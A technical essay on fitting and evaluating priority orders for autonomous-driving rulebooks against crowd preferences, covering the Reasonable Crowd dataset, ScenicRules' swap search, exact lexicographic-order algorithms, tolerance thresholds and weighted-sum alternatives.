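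They say the rulebook arguably outperforms even the random forest in this respect. That seems right, and it shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure, since choosing to hit a pedestrian lowers a model's score no more than misjudging a slightly untidy lane change. One pair can't show how often the fitted models make this mistake, but even a low rate would be alarming for a car on a public road.

The rulebook did worse on a pair involving a pedestrian beside the road. In the first clip, the ego vehicle changes lanes to leave more room. In the second, it stays in its lane and passes closer than rule 4 allows. All 14 annotators still preferred the second clip. Helou and colleagues concluded that the distance requirement may be too strict, and that the crowd saw the lane change as overcautious.

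The next pair involves pedestrians on the road. The first clip has the larger violation of rule 5, but the car is going much faster in the second. Thirty-three of 34 annotators preferred the first clip. Rule 5 already requires more distance at higher speeds, and Helou and colleagues took the vote as a sign that the required distance should increase more steeply, so that passing fast scores worse than passing slowly and somewhat closer.

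A pair with pedestrians on a crosswalk revealed a missing rule. Rule 7 requires the car to yield to vehicles, but no rule gives a pedestrian the right of way on a crosswalk. The vote was 13 to 7, which is weak evidence, since 20 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 26% of the time. The case for a crosswalk rule is strong even without this vote. Helou and colleagues also identified a need for rules about comfort.

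These faults are of different kinds, but changing the priorities would be the wrong way to fix any of them. In the roadside pair, ranking "stay in lane" above "keep clear of pedestrians off the road" would probably match the annotators' choice, but it would also require the car to stay in its lane when it was about to pass within a few centimetres of someone. Shortening the required distance would fix the pair without that side effect. In the crosswalk pair, a new order might happen to favour the right clip, but the rulebook still couldn't detect what the car did wrong.

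If the crowd prefers the clip that the rulebook ranks lower, and that clip does better on at least one rule, then some other order of the rules will reproduce the vote. The original order isn't necessarily wrong, because the score for the decisive rule could be badly designed, or people could be reacting to something that no rule measures. This ambiguity is a serious difficulty for learning priorities from votes. If the preferred clip does no better on any rule, no order can put it first. Counting such pairs of clips would give a minimum number of errors that better priorities can't fix.

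Helou and colleagues suggest adjusting the clearance distances, adding rules, and, after a pair in which a car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, making the priorities less strict. They don't suggest swapping the order of any two of the 14 rules. They chose the pairs they discuss as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each fault is among the rulebook's errors.

On pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed, the random forest made about half as many errors as the rulebook with its tree while using the same 14 scores. The scores therefore contain enough information to avoid many of those errors. But besides reordering rules, the forest can learn to ignore a small breach of an overly strict rule, so we can't tell from this improvement how much changing the priorities alone would help. The remaining errors could come from missing rules, scores that don't reflect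 what people saw, or too few scenarios to learn from.

### A second ranking, from 2026

ScenicRules, which Chang and colleagues published at the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, provides a second test. Its authors sorted 19 rules into seven groups and ranked the groups rather than the individual rules. They used five of the groups in the comparison with the crowd, in this default order:

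1. Safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users.
2. Road-compliance rules, which keep the car where the layout of the road says it should be.
3. Safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother even when breaking them poses no immediate danger.
4. Social-interpretability rules, which make the car's behaviour predictable to others.
5. Precautionary measures, which reduce risks that could arise in the near future.

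Every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. Within a group, rules may have equal rank, or rules that protect vulnerable road users may come first.

The test left out two rule groups, progress and passenger comfort. Chang and colleagues say that including them would not have lowered the accuracy, because they have the lowest priority. This is true for every pair that the rulebook already ranks, since the lowest-priority rules can't overturn a decision made by higher ones. But Chang and colleagues assume that progress and comfort belong at the bottom. If the annotators cared more about hesitation or sharp braking than the rulebook does, this test wouldn't show it.

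Twelve of the remaining 15 rules cover the same subjects as rules in the 2021 list. Of the other three, one is about keeping to the centre of the lane and two are about time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if it kept its current velocity. The newer list drops the rules about yielding to vehicles and keeping clear of parked cars, and it still has no rule about giving way to pedestrians on a crosswalk.

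Before any tuning, this rulebook agreed with 80.9 ± 1.8% of the crowd labels, 2.5 points above the 2021 rulebook with its tree and 1.4 points below the random forest. Chang and colleagues say they designed it independently of the dataset, but the 2021 test was stricter in one respect, because its experts could not have known how any rulebook would do on these clips. By 2026 the dataset and the diagnosis of the first rulebook's faults had been public for years, and Wongpiromsarn had worked on both studies.

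The rules and their scores also changed, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that the 2026 priorities are better. Scores alone can make a large difference. When Chang and colleagues kept their priority order but replaced their clearance scores, which record the worst moment in a clip, with a summed version, accuracy fell from about 81% to 70.8% and the rulebook's choice changed on 292 pairs. That drop is four times the difference between the 2021 and 2026 results.

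The comparison also depends on how each study treats pairs without a winner. According to the *Rulebooks* page of ScenicRules' documentation, its software can rank either clip in a pair higher, or label the two equal or not comparable. The software has no decision tree to settle the last two cases. The documentation's *Evaluation against Human Preferences* page puts pairs without a winner, such as two clips with no violations, in a separate category called "incomparable".

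The same page defines accuracy as the percentage of "human-decided pairs" that the rulebook predicts correctly. Every pair in the dataset has a crowd label, so on a literal reading, unranked pairs count as errors. The 2021 rulebook's accuracy would then be 73.4%, 7.5 points below the 2026 rulebook's. Excluding unranked pairs would raise the 2021 figure to 78.9% and narrow the gap to 2 points.

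## How is a priority order fitted to judgments, and what does fitting gain?

Specialists chose the priorities in both rulebooks before comparing them with the crowd labels. Fitting instead starts from the labels and searches for the order of rules that reproduces as many of them as possible, called the fitted hierarchy. Helou and colleagues left this to future work and expected it to need combinatorial methods once the rules and data grew. Chang and colleagues tried it in 2026. Their best fitted hierarchy agreed with 85.97% of the labels, about five points above their default rulebook, but much of that gain could come from choosing and scoring the priorities on the same pairs.

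### What a label says about an order

The violation scores stay fixed during the search. For each pair of clips, the search uses only which clip does better on each rule, or whether they tie. A total order reproduces a label if the clip the crowd preferred does better on the highest-priority rule on which the two clips differ. An order's fit is the number of labels it reproduces.

A single label is usually consistent with many priority orders. Suppose there are three rules, clearance (C), lane keeping (L) and the speed limit (V), and the preferred clip does better on C and V but worse on L. Four of the six possible orders reproduce this label, all but the two with L on top. If the preferred clip does better on C alone and worse on the other two, only the two orders with C on top reproduce the label. In general, if two clips differ on *n* rules and the preferred clip does better on *k* of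 them, a fraction *k*/*n* of all total orders reproduces the label, because each of the *n* rules ranks highest of the *n* in equally many orders.

The most informative labels are therefore the ones where the preferred clip loses on most rules and wins on few.

### Ten labels and six orders

In this invented example, every clip breaks exactly one rule, so each pair sets one rule directly against another.

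| Rules in conflict | Pairs | Crowd's choices |
|---|---|---|
| C and L | 4 | Accepts the L breach 3 times, the C breach once |
| C and V | 3 | Accepts the V breach twice, the C breach once |
| L and V | 3 | Accepts the L breach twice, the V breach once |

When a person accepts a breach of rule L to avoid a breach of rule C, that choice supports ranking C above L. A priority order scores one point for each choice it reproduces.

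| Order, highest first | C and L | C and V | L and V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, V, L | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C, L, V | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| V, C, L | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| V, L, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| L, C, V | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| L, V, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The fitted priority order is C, V, L, which matches 7 of the 10 labels. No order can match more, because the other three labels go against the majority in their own row.

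A search doesn't have to score all six orders. Suppose it starts from C, L, V, which scores 6, and tries each possible swap of two rules. Swapping C with either L or V gives 4, and swapping L and V gives 7. The search therefore moves to C, V, L and tries the swaps again. Every swap now lowers the score, so it stops, having found the best order in one step.

However, if one of the two L-V labels that accepted the L breach had gone the other way, C, L, V would have beaten C, V, L by 7 to 6. The only evidence for ranking the speed limit above lane keeping is a 2 to 1 split, and three coin flips always split at least that unevenly. A crowd label can rest on a 6 to 4 vote, so one or two annotators could have reversed the result. The fitted order alone doesn't show that its ranking of V above L is less certain than its ranking of C above L.

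A partial order could leave L and V unranked, which seems to reflect this evidence more faithfully, but whether it scores better depends on how unranked pairs are counted. With C above both of the others, the partial order ranks seven pairs and gets five right. That is 71% of the pairs it ranks, slightly more than the 70% for C, V, L, but only 50% of all ten. Ranking C above L and leaving V out would get 75% of four pairs right. A search that ignored unranked pairs would therefore favor rulebooks that leave pairs unranked, so a fit has to count those pairs as misses, or at least penalize them somewhat.

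### How many orders are there?

The 14 rules in the 2021 rulebook have 14!, or 87,178,291,200, possible total orders. There are far more partial orders. Helou and colleagues give an upper limit by allowing three possibilities for each of the 91 pairs of rules, where either the first ranks higher, the second does, or neither does. That makes 3⁹¹, or about 2.6 × 10⁴³.

This limit includes impossible combinations. For three rules the limit is 27, but two of those combinations are cycles, such as C above L, L above V and V above C. Another six rank one rule above a second and the second above a third, but leave the first and third unranked, which isn't possible in a preorder, so only 19 orders remain. Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders for their 19 rules at more than 10³⁵.

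If unranked pairs count as misses, the search can ignore partial orders. Adding priorities never reverses a strict preference, so any partial order can be extended to a total order that reproduces the same labels and perhaps a few more. Partial orders can still show which priorities the data don't determine.

Chang and colleagues shrink the search further by reordering whole groups of rules. Their seven groups can be ordered in 5,040 ways. The five groups they test against the crowd's judgments can be ordered in 120 ways, or 24 if the safety-critical group is fixed at the top. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a similar structure, in which rules form classes of equal priority and the classes form a total order.

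Grouping rules also limits which rankings can be fitted. The 2021 experts' ranking places driving on the correct side of the road below keeping clear of pedestrians and above keeping clear of moving vehicles. If one group contained all the clearance rules, no order of groups could reproduce that ranking, however many labels supported it.

### Searching by swaps

The ScenicRules priority algorithm is the search from the C, L, V example, with groups in place of single rules. Its input is an initial rulebook and a set of labelled pairs. Its 20 lines do the following:

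1. Take the initial rulebook as the current one, calculate its agreement with the labels, and mark the search as unfinished (lines 1 to 3).
2. Begin a pass. Provisionally mark the search as finished, and record the current order and its agreement as the best so far (lines 4 to 7).
3. For each pair of groups, swap the two in the current order and calculate the agreement of the result (lines 8 to 10).
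4. If that agreement is strictly higher than the best so far, record the new order as the best and mark the search as unfinished (lines 11 to 15).
5. After trying every pair, make the best recorded order the current one (lines 16 to 18).
6. If the search is still unfinished, begin another pass. Otherwise, return the current order (lines 19 and 20).

Every trial swap in a pass starts from the same order, so each pass adopts at most one swap, the one that most increases the number of reproduced labels. The algorithm must eventually stop, because each adopted swap raises that number, which can't exceed the size of the dataset.

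Step 4 adopts a swap only if it strictly improves agreement, so the existing order stays when a swap leaves agreement unchanged. If the labels contain no conflict between two groups, their relative priority therefore usually comes from the initial rulebook, not the crowd. The fitted hierarchy mixes expert and crowd priorities, and readers can tell them apart only if they know which swaps the search adopted.

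Chang and colleagues also offer a conservative variant that swaps only neighbouring groups. They recommend it when the experts' initial order is mostly reliable, because it preserves more of that order. With four movable groups, it tries three swaps per pass instead of six.

The conservative variant gets stuck more easily. Suppose there are three labels for each conflict between C, L and V. Two of three favour C over L, two of three favour L over V, and all three favour V over C. The order C, L, V reproduces four of the nine labels. Swapping either C with L or L with V lowers this to three, so the conservative search stops. The unrestricted search can also swap C with V, which gives V, L, C and reproduces five. One more swap gives V, C, L, which reproduces six, the most possible. On other data the unrestricted search can get stuck too, because it never accepts a swap that reproduces fewer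 labels.

### Exact and genetic searches

Researchers studied lexicographic orders long before rulebooks, mostly as models of how people choose products. In *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, Moussa and Liu (2019) gave an exact algorithm for the same task, finding the list of attributes that reproduces the most pairwise choices. They cite earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the number of attributes grows.

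For 14 rules, however, a computer can easily find an exact answer. Once a set of rules occupies the top of the order, the only pairs left to decide are those that tie on every rule in the set, regardless of how the set is ordered. So for each possible top set, Moussa and Liu's algorithm needs to keep only the best internal order.

In the ten-label example, when the top set is C and V, ranking C above V reproduces seven labels and ranking V above C reproduces six. The second order will reproduce fewer labels however the rules below are ordered, so the algorithm drops it. With seven rules in the top set, the same step eliminates 5,039 of their 5,040 orders. The algorithm builds larger sets from smaller ones by trying each rule in the lowest place and adding the labels that rule reproduces there.

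For 14 rules, this takes 114,688 such trials, whereas testing every complete order would take 87 billion. For 19 rules, it takes about five million trials, each with at most 1,682 pairs to check, which an ordinary computer can handle. A rulebook also makes the problem easier than the one Moussa and Liu solved. They had to learn which values of an attribute people prefer, such as white cars over blue ones, but in a rulebook a lower violation score is always better.

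So the size of the search isn't a convincing reason to group 14 or 19 rules. Chang and colleagues give a better reason, that most of the possible orders are hard to interpret or justify. Grouping also gives the search fewer opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data. Computation becomes a serious reason for grouping at around 200 rules, nuTonomy's estimate for covering a whole jurisdiction's traffic rules, because each additional rule slightly more than doubles the work.

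For larger problems, Moussa and Liu propose a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random lists and selects the 50 that reproduce the most choices. It then creates new lists by shuffling the order of attributes in the selected ones, or the order of values within one attribute. After 100 generations, it returns the best list.

They tested both methods on artificial data. They used a hidden random list of ten attributes, with five values each, to generate datasets of 1,000 to a million choices, then reversed 15% of the choices to imitate noise. They fitted the methods to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The exact algorithm predicted the test choices best, the genetic algorithm came within one percentage point of it, and an older greedy method did worst. The exact algorithm was also faster than the genetic one on every dataset.

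The older greedy method differs from the swap search that Chang and colleagues use in ScenicRules, so its poor result isn't evidence against that search. The genetic algorithm's result is mildly encouraging for the swap search, because both methods improve complete orders by rearranging them. But a lexicographic list generated the artificial choices, and the errors were independent. Driving data lack both advantages. Even the smallest fitting set had 800 choices, about half the size of the whole Reasonable Crowd dataset.

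The kind of data also changes how hard the search is. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) studied records, such as past sales, that show what people chose but not what they rejected. They looked for the order that places the chosen items as high as possible on average. For ordinary lexicographic orders, they proved that finding the best one takes polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly than in the exact search over pairs. They also showed that the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes.

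Recordings of real drivers resemble data of this kind in that they contain only the path taken, but they differ in which alternatives were available. Fargier and colleagues rank a choice against every combination of attribute values, while a driver behind a stationary vehicle may have no path that follows every rule. A method that ignored which paths were available would treat a forced lane crossing as evidence that the driver doesn't mind crossing lanes.

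### Tuning the rules instead of their order

Chang and colleagues have a separate algorithm for adjusting settings within the rules, such as the required clearance. It can correct faults that reordering the rules can't, such as a clearance requirement that is too strict.

The algorithm goes through the rules once, from highest to lowest priority. If a rule has an adjustable setting, the algorithm tries every value on a list of candidates and keeps the one that gives the highest agreement with the labels. Higher rules come first because they decide more comparisons.

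Tuning ten rules one at a time, from highest priority to lowest, takes 50 trials if each has five candidate values, while testing every combination would take 9,765,625. ScenicRules' software also stores each rule's result for each clip and setting, so it never scores the same case twice. However, the algorithm never returns to a higher rule after changing the lower ones, even though a different setting for the higher rule might then be best.

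In the published version, the search for each rule starts from an agreement of minus infinity instead of the existing setting's agreement, so the first candidate always replaces the existing value. If the list of candidates omits that value, tuning can lower agreement, whereas the priority algorithm can never lower agreement on the labels it uses.

With tuned settings, accuracy rose from 80.9 ± 1.8% to 81.8 ± 2.0%. Chang and colleagues used the same five-part split and ten random seeds as the 2021 models, so the test pairs came from scenarios not used to choose the settings. The 0.9-point gain is small, about 15 pairs, and is less than the spread of either result. It may well be real, but the tuned rulebook is still half a point below the 2021 random forest.

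### A separate order for every scenario

The larger gain comes from changing the priorities. Chang and colleagues argue that the right order depends on context. For example, an ambulance on duty might rank progress above road compliance, and a car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. To test this on the Reasonable Crowd data, they fitted a separate order of rule groups to each of the 92 scenarios, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top.

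The counts in the last column can be calculated from the percentages if every pair has equal weight. The default figure differs slightly from the 80.9% above because it is calculated on the whole dataset at once.

| Priorities | Accuracy | Labels reproduced, of 1,682 |
|---|---|---|
| Default order in every scenario | 80.97% | about 1,362 |
| Own order for each scenario, neighbouring swaps | 85.08% | about 1,431 |
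| Own order for each scenario, any swaps | 85.97% | about 1,446 |
| Own order for each scenario, all orders tried | 85.97% | about 1,446 |

The unrestricted swap search did as well as trying every order, and it finished within two passes. If the second pass only confirmed that no further swap helped, no scenario needed more than one swap. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, but the search can save little computation when there are only 24 orders to try. Two passes of six swaps, plus the initial order, already require 13 evaluations. The result shows that the search rarely gets stuck on a problem this small, but it gives little information about how the search would perform with seven groups or 19 separate rules.

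The higher accuracy doesn't confirm that human preferences depend on context, although Chang and colleagues conclude that it does. The algorithm adopts a swap only if it raises agreement, so a separate order for each scenario must do at least as well as the default on the labels used to choose it. This would be true even if everyone applied the same priorities everywhere. The gain would be evidence about context only if it also appeared on pairs that weren't used in the search.

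Chang and colleagues don't say whether they held any pairs back when fitting the scenario orders. They describe the five-part split for tuning the settings but mention none for these orders. They report the accuracies of the default and tuned rulebooks with a spread across test parts, but give single numbers for the scenario orders, as they do for alternative rule formulas, whose results they calculated on the whole dataset without a split. According to ScenicRules' documentation, its optimization works "on the training split", and both the swap search and the exhaustive search over groups are among its options. But the documentation doesn't explain how that would apply to an order belonging to a single scenario. The 2021 split would have needed changes, because it puts all of a scenario's pairs into the same part, which would leave a scenario in the test part with no pairs for fitting its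 own order.

Chang and colleagues probably chose each order and measured its accuracy on the same pairs. If so, 85.97% is an upper limit on the accuracy that reordering these groups can achieve on this dataset, with safety fixed on top and the rule settings unchanged. It doesn't estimate how well the fitted orders would predict new judgments, so it isn't comparable to the random forest's 82.3%, which Helou and colleagues measured on unseen scenarios.

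### How much could chance explain?

An average scenario has about 18 pairs, and its fitted order is chosen from 24 possible orders. Fitting gains about 84 labels over the default across 92 scenarios, or 0.91 per scenario. Choosing the best of 24 orders for each scenario might produce a gain of that size by chance.

Suppose that in each scenario, swapping two groups would change the rulebook's prediction on six pairs, and that the labels on those pairs are decided by coin flips. Either order would match three labels on average. Keeping whichever order matches more labels would give 3.94 matches on average, a gain of 0.94 even though the labels reflect no real preference. This swap alone would account for the whole reported improvement, before the search had considered any other order.

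That calculation overstates how much Chang and colleagues could gain by chance, because the crowd's labels are mostly not coin flips. If each of the six labels independently had an 80% chance of agreeing with the default order, the swap would rarely win, and the average gain would be only 0.04.

The labels aren't independent, because each clip appears in about six pairs. If annotators dislike a clip for a reason that no rule measures, such as a jerky turn, the rulebook may mispredict all of that clip's pairs. In the extreme case, all six labels agree with the default with 80% probability and all six disagree with 20% probability. A swap that reverses all six predictions then gains six labels in one scenario out of five, or 1.2 per scenario on average.

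These three cases are simplified, and the truth is presumably somewhere among them. They show that the published figures are consistent with either a mostly real gain or no real gain. The share of the gain due to chance depends on how many pairs each swap affects and how strongly those pairs' labels are correlated. Anyone with the dataset could measure both.

Even a real gain might not come from adapting the order to context. Chang and colleagues compare 92 fitted orders with one default order that they wrote themselves, and they don't report fitting one order to all the scenarios together. If the crowd generally cares more about predictable driving than the default order reflects, swapping the same two rules in every scenario could provide much of the improvement.

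In a scenario that Chang and colleagues use as an illustration, several pedestrians come close to the ego vehicle, and the default rulebook favours a sudden move away from them, such as a lane change. Most annotators preferred the vehicle to hold its course. The fitted order for that scenario reproduces this preference by ranking social-interpretability rules above safety-enhancing ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may instead be excusing a small gap because the pedestrians caused it. They propose distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle initiates from those that others initiate.

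The crowd made a similar choice in the 2021 pair with a pedestrian beside the road, and Helou and colleagues blamed an overly strict distance requirement. So the same kind of vote could justify a new order, a new setting or a new rule about responsibility. The swap search can only suggest a new order, but it does identify scenarios where something is wrong, and Chang and colleagues recommend using it to find cases for refinement. They also say that learning preferences accurately from data is still an unsolved challenge.

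### A test that would settle it

Researchers could run a better test with the existing votes. For each scenario, they would remove one clip and all the pairs that include it, fit an order to the remaining pairs, and use it to predict the removed pairs. They would repeat this for every clip. Removing single pairs at random would be too lenient, because other pairs with the same clips would remain in the fitting data.

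Because Bradley-Terry labels depend on all the votes in a scenario, a fair test would recalculate the labels without the votes about the removed clip, or use the majority vote on each pair.

The scenario's own order should then be compared, on the same removed pairs, with the default order and with a single order fitted to all the other scenarios. If the single fitted order scores higher than the default, the experts' priorities were partly wrong for this crowd. If the scenario's own order also scores higher than the single fitted one, that would be evidence that priorities change with context. If neither happens, the 85.97% came mostly from choosing and scoring the order on the same data.

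A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because removing a clip leaves about 12 labeled pairs for fitting, which may be too few to find the right order even if context does matter. For this purpose, collecting votes on many more clips from about ten scenarios would be more useful than adding new scenarios with six clips each.

A car on the road will encounter scenarios that nobody has voted on, so it can't rely on an order fitted to each exact scenario. It would need orders for recognizable types of situation, such as pedestrians beside the road or a blocked lane, with the types defined before anyone looks at the votes. To test this, one would fit one order per type and predict the labels in new scenarios of the same type. Chang and colleagues' ambulance example has the right form, because whether the vehicle is an ambulance is known before it has to choose a path.

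### Learning within a fixed order

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, take the priority order of the traffic rules as given instead of fitting it. They write the rules as formulas in a logic for signals that change over time, then learn weights inside those formulas from a person's choices between pairs of drives. The weights must score each preferred drive above the alternative, and the method guarantees that the result still obeys the specified rules.

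A pilot study tested this approach with human subjects in two simulated situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The approach captured people's preferences about as well as existing methods and did clearly better when safety was also considered. Two situations are very few, but the approach is attractive because even a strange set of votes can only change how the car approaches a stop sign, not whether it obeys the sign.

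*A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) goes further by learning both the settings of the rules and the logical connections between them, such as when a car may exceed the speed limit to overtake safely. It learns from recordings of human driving instead of choices between clips. These recordings contain mostly good driving, so rules that accept all behaviour could fit them perfectly. The training therefore also limits how much behaviour the rules accept, which removes the need for examples of accidents. A fitted order of C, L and V has no direct counterpart to the overtaking rule, because it places the speed limit either above or below lane keeping, whatever the car is trying to do.

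## Should a small breach of a high rule outweigh a large breach of a lower one?

In one pair of clips from the Reasonable Crowd dataset, the ego vehicle passes far too close to a vehicle on its right in the first clip and strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the second. All 14 annotators preferred the second clip. The experts' rulebook ranks the first clip higher because driving on the correct side of the road (rule 8) outranks keeping clear of vehicles on the right (rule 10), and under a strict order the sizes of the two breaches make no difference.

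Swapping the two rules would get this pair right, but it could easily get others wrong. Suppose people judge two more pairs of clips. In the first pair, they prefer a car that crosses the centre line by 20 cm to one that passes another vehicle 80 cm too close. In the second, they prefer a car that passes 10 cm too close to one that drives two metres over the line. If the clips differ on no other rules, ranking the centre line first gets the first pair wrong, and ranking clearance first gets the second wrong. No strict order gets both right, because the pairs differ only in the size of the breaches.

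Helou and colleagues don't report how many pairs of the second sort the dataset contains, so a swap might still raise accuracy. But a car following the swapped order would drive two metres into the oncoming lane to avoid passing 10 cm too close. They suggest a less strict priority structure instead, which could ignore a breach of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data.

### Two kinds of tolerance

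A rulebook can ignore small breaches in two ways. It can treat any violation score below a threshold as zero, or it can ignore a difference between two clips' scores if the difference is below a threshold.

For example, three clips P, Q and R might score (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with the score on the higher rule first and the lower rule second. Lower scores are better, and the threshold is 1.5. The table shows which clip wins each comparison.

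| Comparison | Strict order | Scores below 1.5 count as zero | Differences below 1.5 ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | Q | Q |
| Q and R | Q | Q | R |
| P and R | P | P | P |

With the first kind of tolerance, Q's score on the higher rule becomes zero, so Q ties with P there and wins on the lower rule. R's score of 2 is above the threshold, so R still loses to both. The ranking is Q, P, R, which is consistent.

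With the second kind, P and Q differ by only 1 on the higher rule, so the lower rule determines the order and Q beats P. Q and R also differ by only 1, so R beats Q. But P and R differ by 2, which is enough for the higher rule to determine the order, so P beats R and the three preferences form a cycle.

A cycle like this is a practical problem for a car. Suppose its planner goes through the candidate paths one at a time and keeps the better of each new path and the best so far. With these three clips, it will always choose whichever one it examined last.

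The first kind can't produce a cycle, because it changes each clip's score independently of the other clips and then applies the ordinary comparison, which Censi and colleagues proved is transitive. Their proof doesn't cover the second kind, which depends on which two clips are being compared.

A planner could avoid the cycle by comparing all the clips at once. It would find the best score on the higher rule, keep every clip within 1.5 of that score, and choose the one that does best on the lower rule. From P, Q and R, it would keep P and Q and choose Q. But if P weren't available, it would keep Q and R and choose R. The choice between Q and R would depend on whether P was available, even though the planner chooses P in neither case.

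The second kind of tolerance is the older idea. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, trace it to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed it in 1969 because a strict order seems unreasonable when two options barely differ on the most important attribute. In experiments with gambles, Tversky found that people's choices were sometimes intransitive, though later experiments did not conclusively support this. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) gives another reason to ignore small differences, since the values themselves may be imprecise. It also distinguishes intransitive preferences from cyclic ones. If someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, their preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, because no option is preferred to A.

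Goswami and colleagues point out that strict priority does no harm when options never differ by trivial amounts, as with two phones that have clearly different prices and cameras. The Reasonable Crowd clips are somewhat similar, because each scenario offers only a few alternatives, many of them picked by hand. A planner is more likely to compare paths that differ by a few centimetres, so strict priority could cause more trouble on the road than the dataset suggests.

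The first kind of tolerance has two drawbacks. It moves the sharp cutoff from zero to 1.5 but doesn't soften it. A clip that scores 1.4 counts as zero, and a clip that scores 1.6 still ranks below it, however much better the second clip does on lower rules. The car also has no reason to reduce a breach that is already below the threshold. A designer can fix the second problem by splitting the rule in two. One part scores only serious incursions onto the wrong side of the road and stays where rule 8 is now. The other scores any incursion and goes below the clearance rules. The result is still an ordinary rulebook, with all the usual guarantees.

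Chang and colleagues tried something close to a threshold on this rule. Their default score counts any part of the car on the wrong side of the road. A variant counts only the car's centre point, so it tolerates an incursion of nearly half the car's width. With the variant, accuracy fell from 80.97% to 78.95%, a net loss of about 34 labels, and the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs. If every change was from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about three-quarters of them were from right to wrong. Half a car's width is a large allowance, and a smaller one might do better. Still, annotators evidently cared about many of the incursions that the variant ignores, so one unanimous pair is a weak basis for relaxing the rule.

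### Inferring the tolerance from choices

The threshold can be learned from people's choices instead of guessed by a designer. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method called LORI that learns the threshold along with the objectives and their order. LORI uses rewards, where higher is better, so a violation score would enter with a minus sign.

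For each objective *i*, let *dᵢ* be clip *x*'s lead over clip *y*. The probability that *x* counts as clearly better on that objective is

*pᵢ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*αᵢ*(*dᵢ* − *εᵢ*)))

The threshold *εᵢ* is the lead at which this probability reaches one half. The number *αᵢ* measures consistency. When it is large, the outcome is nearly certain on either side of the threshold, and when it is small, the outcome is noisy. The probability that *y* counts as clearly better has the same form, with −*dᵢ* in place of *dᵢ*. Whatever probability is left, *qᵢ*, is the chance that the difference doesn't count. Only then does the comparison move to the next objective, so the probability that someone prefers *x* is

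*p₁* + *q₁p₂* + *q₁q₂p₃* + …

This is the second kind of tolerance with noise added, and it can produce the same cycle. With thresholds of 1.5 and an *α* of 4 for both rules, the formula gives a 78% chance of preferring Q to P, 78% for R over Q, and 88% for P over R. With an *α* of 1, a preference for Q over P is only slightly more likely than the reverse, at 42% against 39%, with no preference the rest of the time. Hüyük and colleagues think the model should be able to express intransitivity. They show that a single reward with a threshold can't, because if *x* leads *y* and *y* leads *z*, each by more than the threshold, then *x* leads *z* by more than twice the threshold.

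They fit the model by searching for the rewards and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. The input is the number of times people preferred each option to the other, so the model can be fitted to contradictory choices, whether these come from one inconsistent person or from a group that disagrees. The Reasonable Crowd dataset has counts of this form. Using them directly would give a 14 to 0 vote more influence than an 8 to 6 vote, whereas the crowd labels treat the two votes alike. It would also be fairer to a model that can predict cycles, since the crowd labels never contain any.

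Hüyük and colleagues tested their method, LORI, on medical decisions. In a simulated cancer treatment, the first objective was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at five or above, and the second was to shrink the tumour. Counts above five earned no extra reward, which is the first kind of tolerance, so this test combined both kinds. They fitted LORI to 1,000 simulated choices and tested it on 1,000 more. It predicted 92.4 ± 2.7% of the new choices, against 89.1 ± 0.6% for a method that learned a single reward from the same data. LORI had the right form from the start, because the simulated expert had ordered objectives. Even so, its lead of 3.3 points is only slightly larger than the 2.7-point spread in its own results.

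Their second test used decisions about which patients received donated livers in the United States in 2019. It compared how urgently patients needed a transplant with how much longer they would live if they got one, both measured in days. The single-reward method estimated a constant exchange rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. LORI estimated a roughly constant rate only for differences in need below about 60 days. Above 65 days, no benefit was large enough to outweigh the difference. Hüyük and colleagues note that this fits American practice, in which organs are offered first to the sickest patients, whose doctors may decline and wait for a better match.

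A similar pattern would explain the vote on driving on the wrong side of the road. People may accept a small incursion to gain clearance but refuse a large one however much clearance it gains. But LORI would need a restriction before anyone used it to set a car's priorities, because it learns the order of objectives from the choices and does not guarantee that avoiding collisions will rank first.

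### Adding the rules up

Weights account for degree more directly. The logistic regression from the 2021 study in effect adds up each clip's weighted violation scores and predicts that people will choose the clip with the lower total. A weight of 2 on the centre line and 1 on clearance would get both invented pairs right, which no strict order could do. In the first pair, crossing the line scores 40 and passing too close scores 80, so the car should cross. In the second, crossing scores 400 and passing slightly too close scores 10, so the car should stay in its lane and pass.

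Totals can't form cycles, because each clip has one number. However, a plain weighted sum can't reproduce every consistent ranking. With a weight of *w* on the higher rule, clips P, Q and R have totals of 4, *w* + 2 and 2*w*. P is best if *w* is above 2, R is best if it is below 2, and all three tie at exactly 2. No weight makes Q the outright winner, although the first kind of tolerance does. Squaring the scores before weighting and adding them can also make Q win, since a weight of 2 would then give totals of 16, 6 and 8.

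Weights also cannot fully imitate a strict order when the scores are continuous. For a 1 cm advantage on the higher rule to outweigh 4 m on the lower one, the weight must be above 400. For a 1 mm advantage, it must be above 4,000, and no fixed weight is large enough for every possible advantage. *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023) uses a single reward that does respect priorities, but it ranks drives by which rules they satisfy. Fourteen rules have only 16,384 combinations of kept and broken, so one number can represent that ranking exactly. However, the ranking ignores the size of a breach, which was the reason for considering weights.

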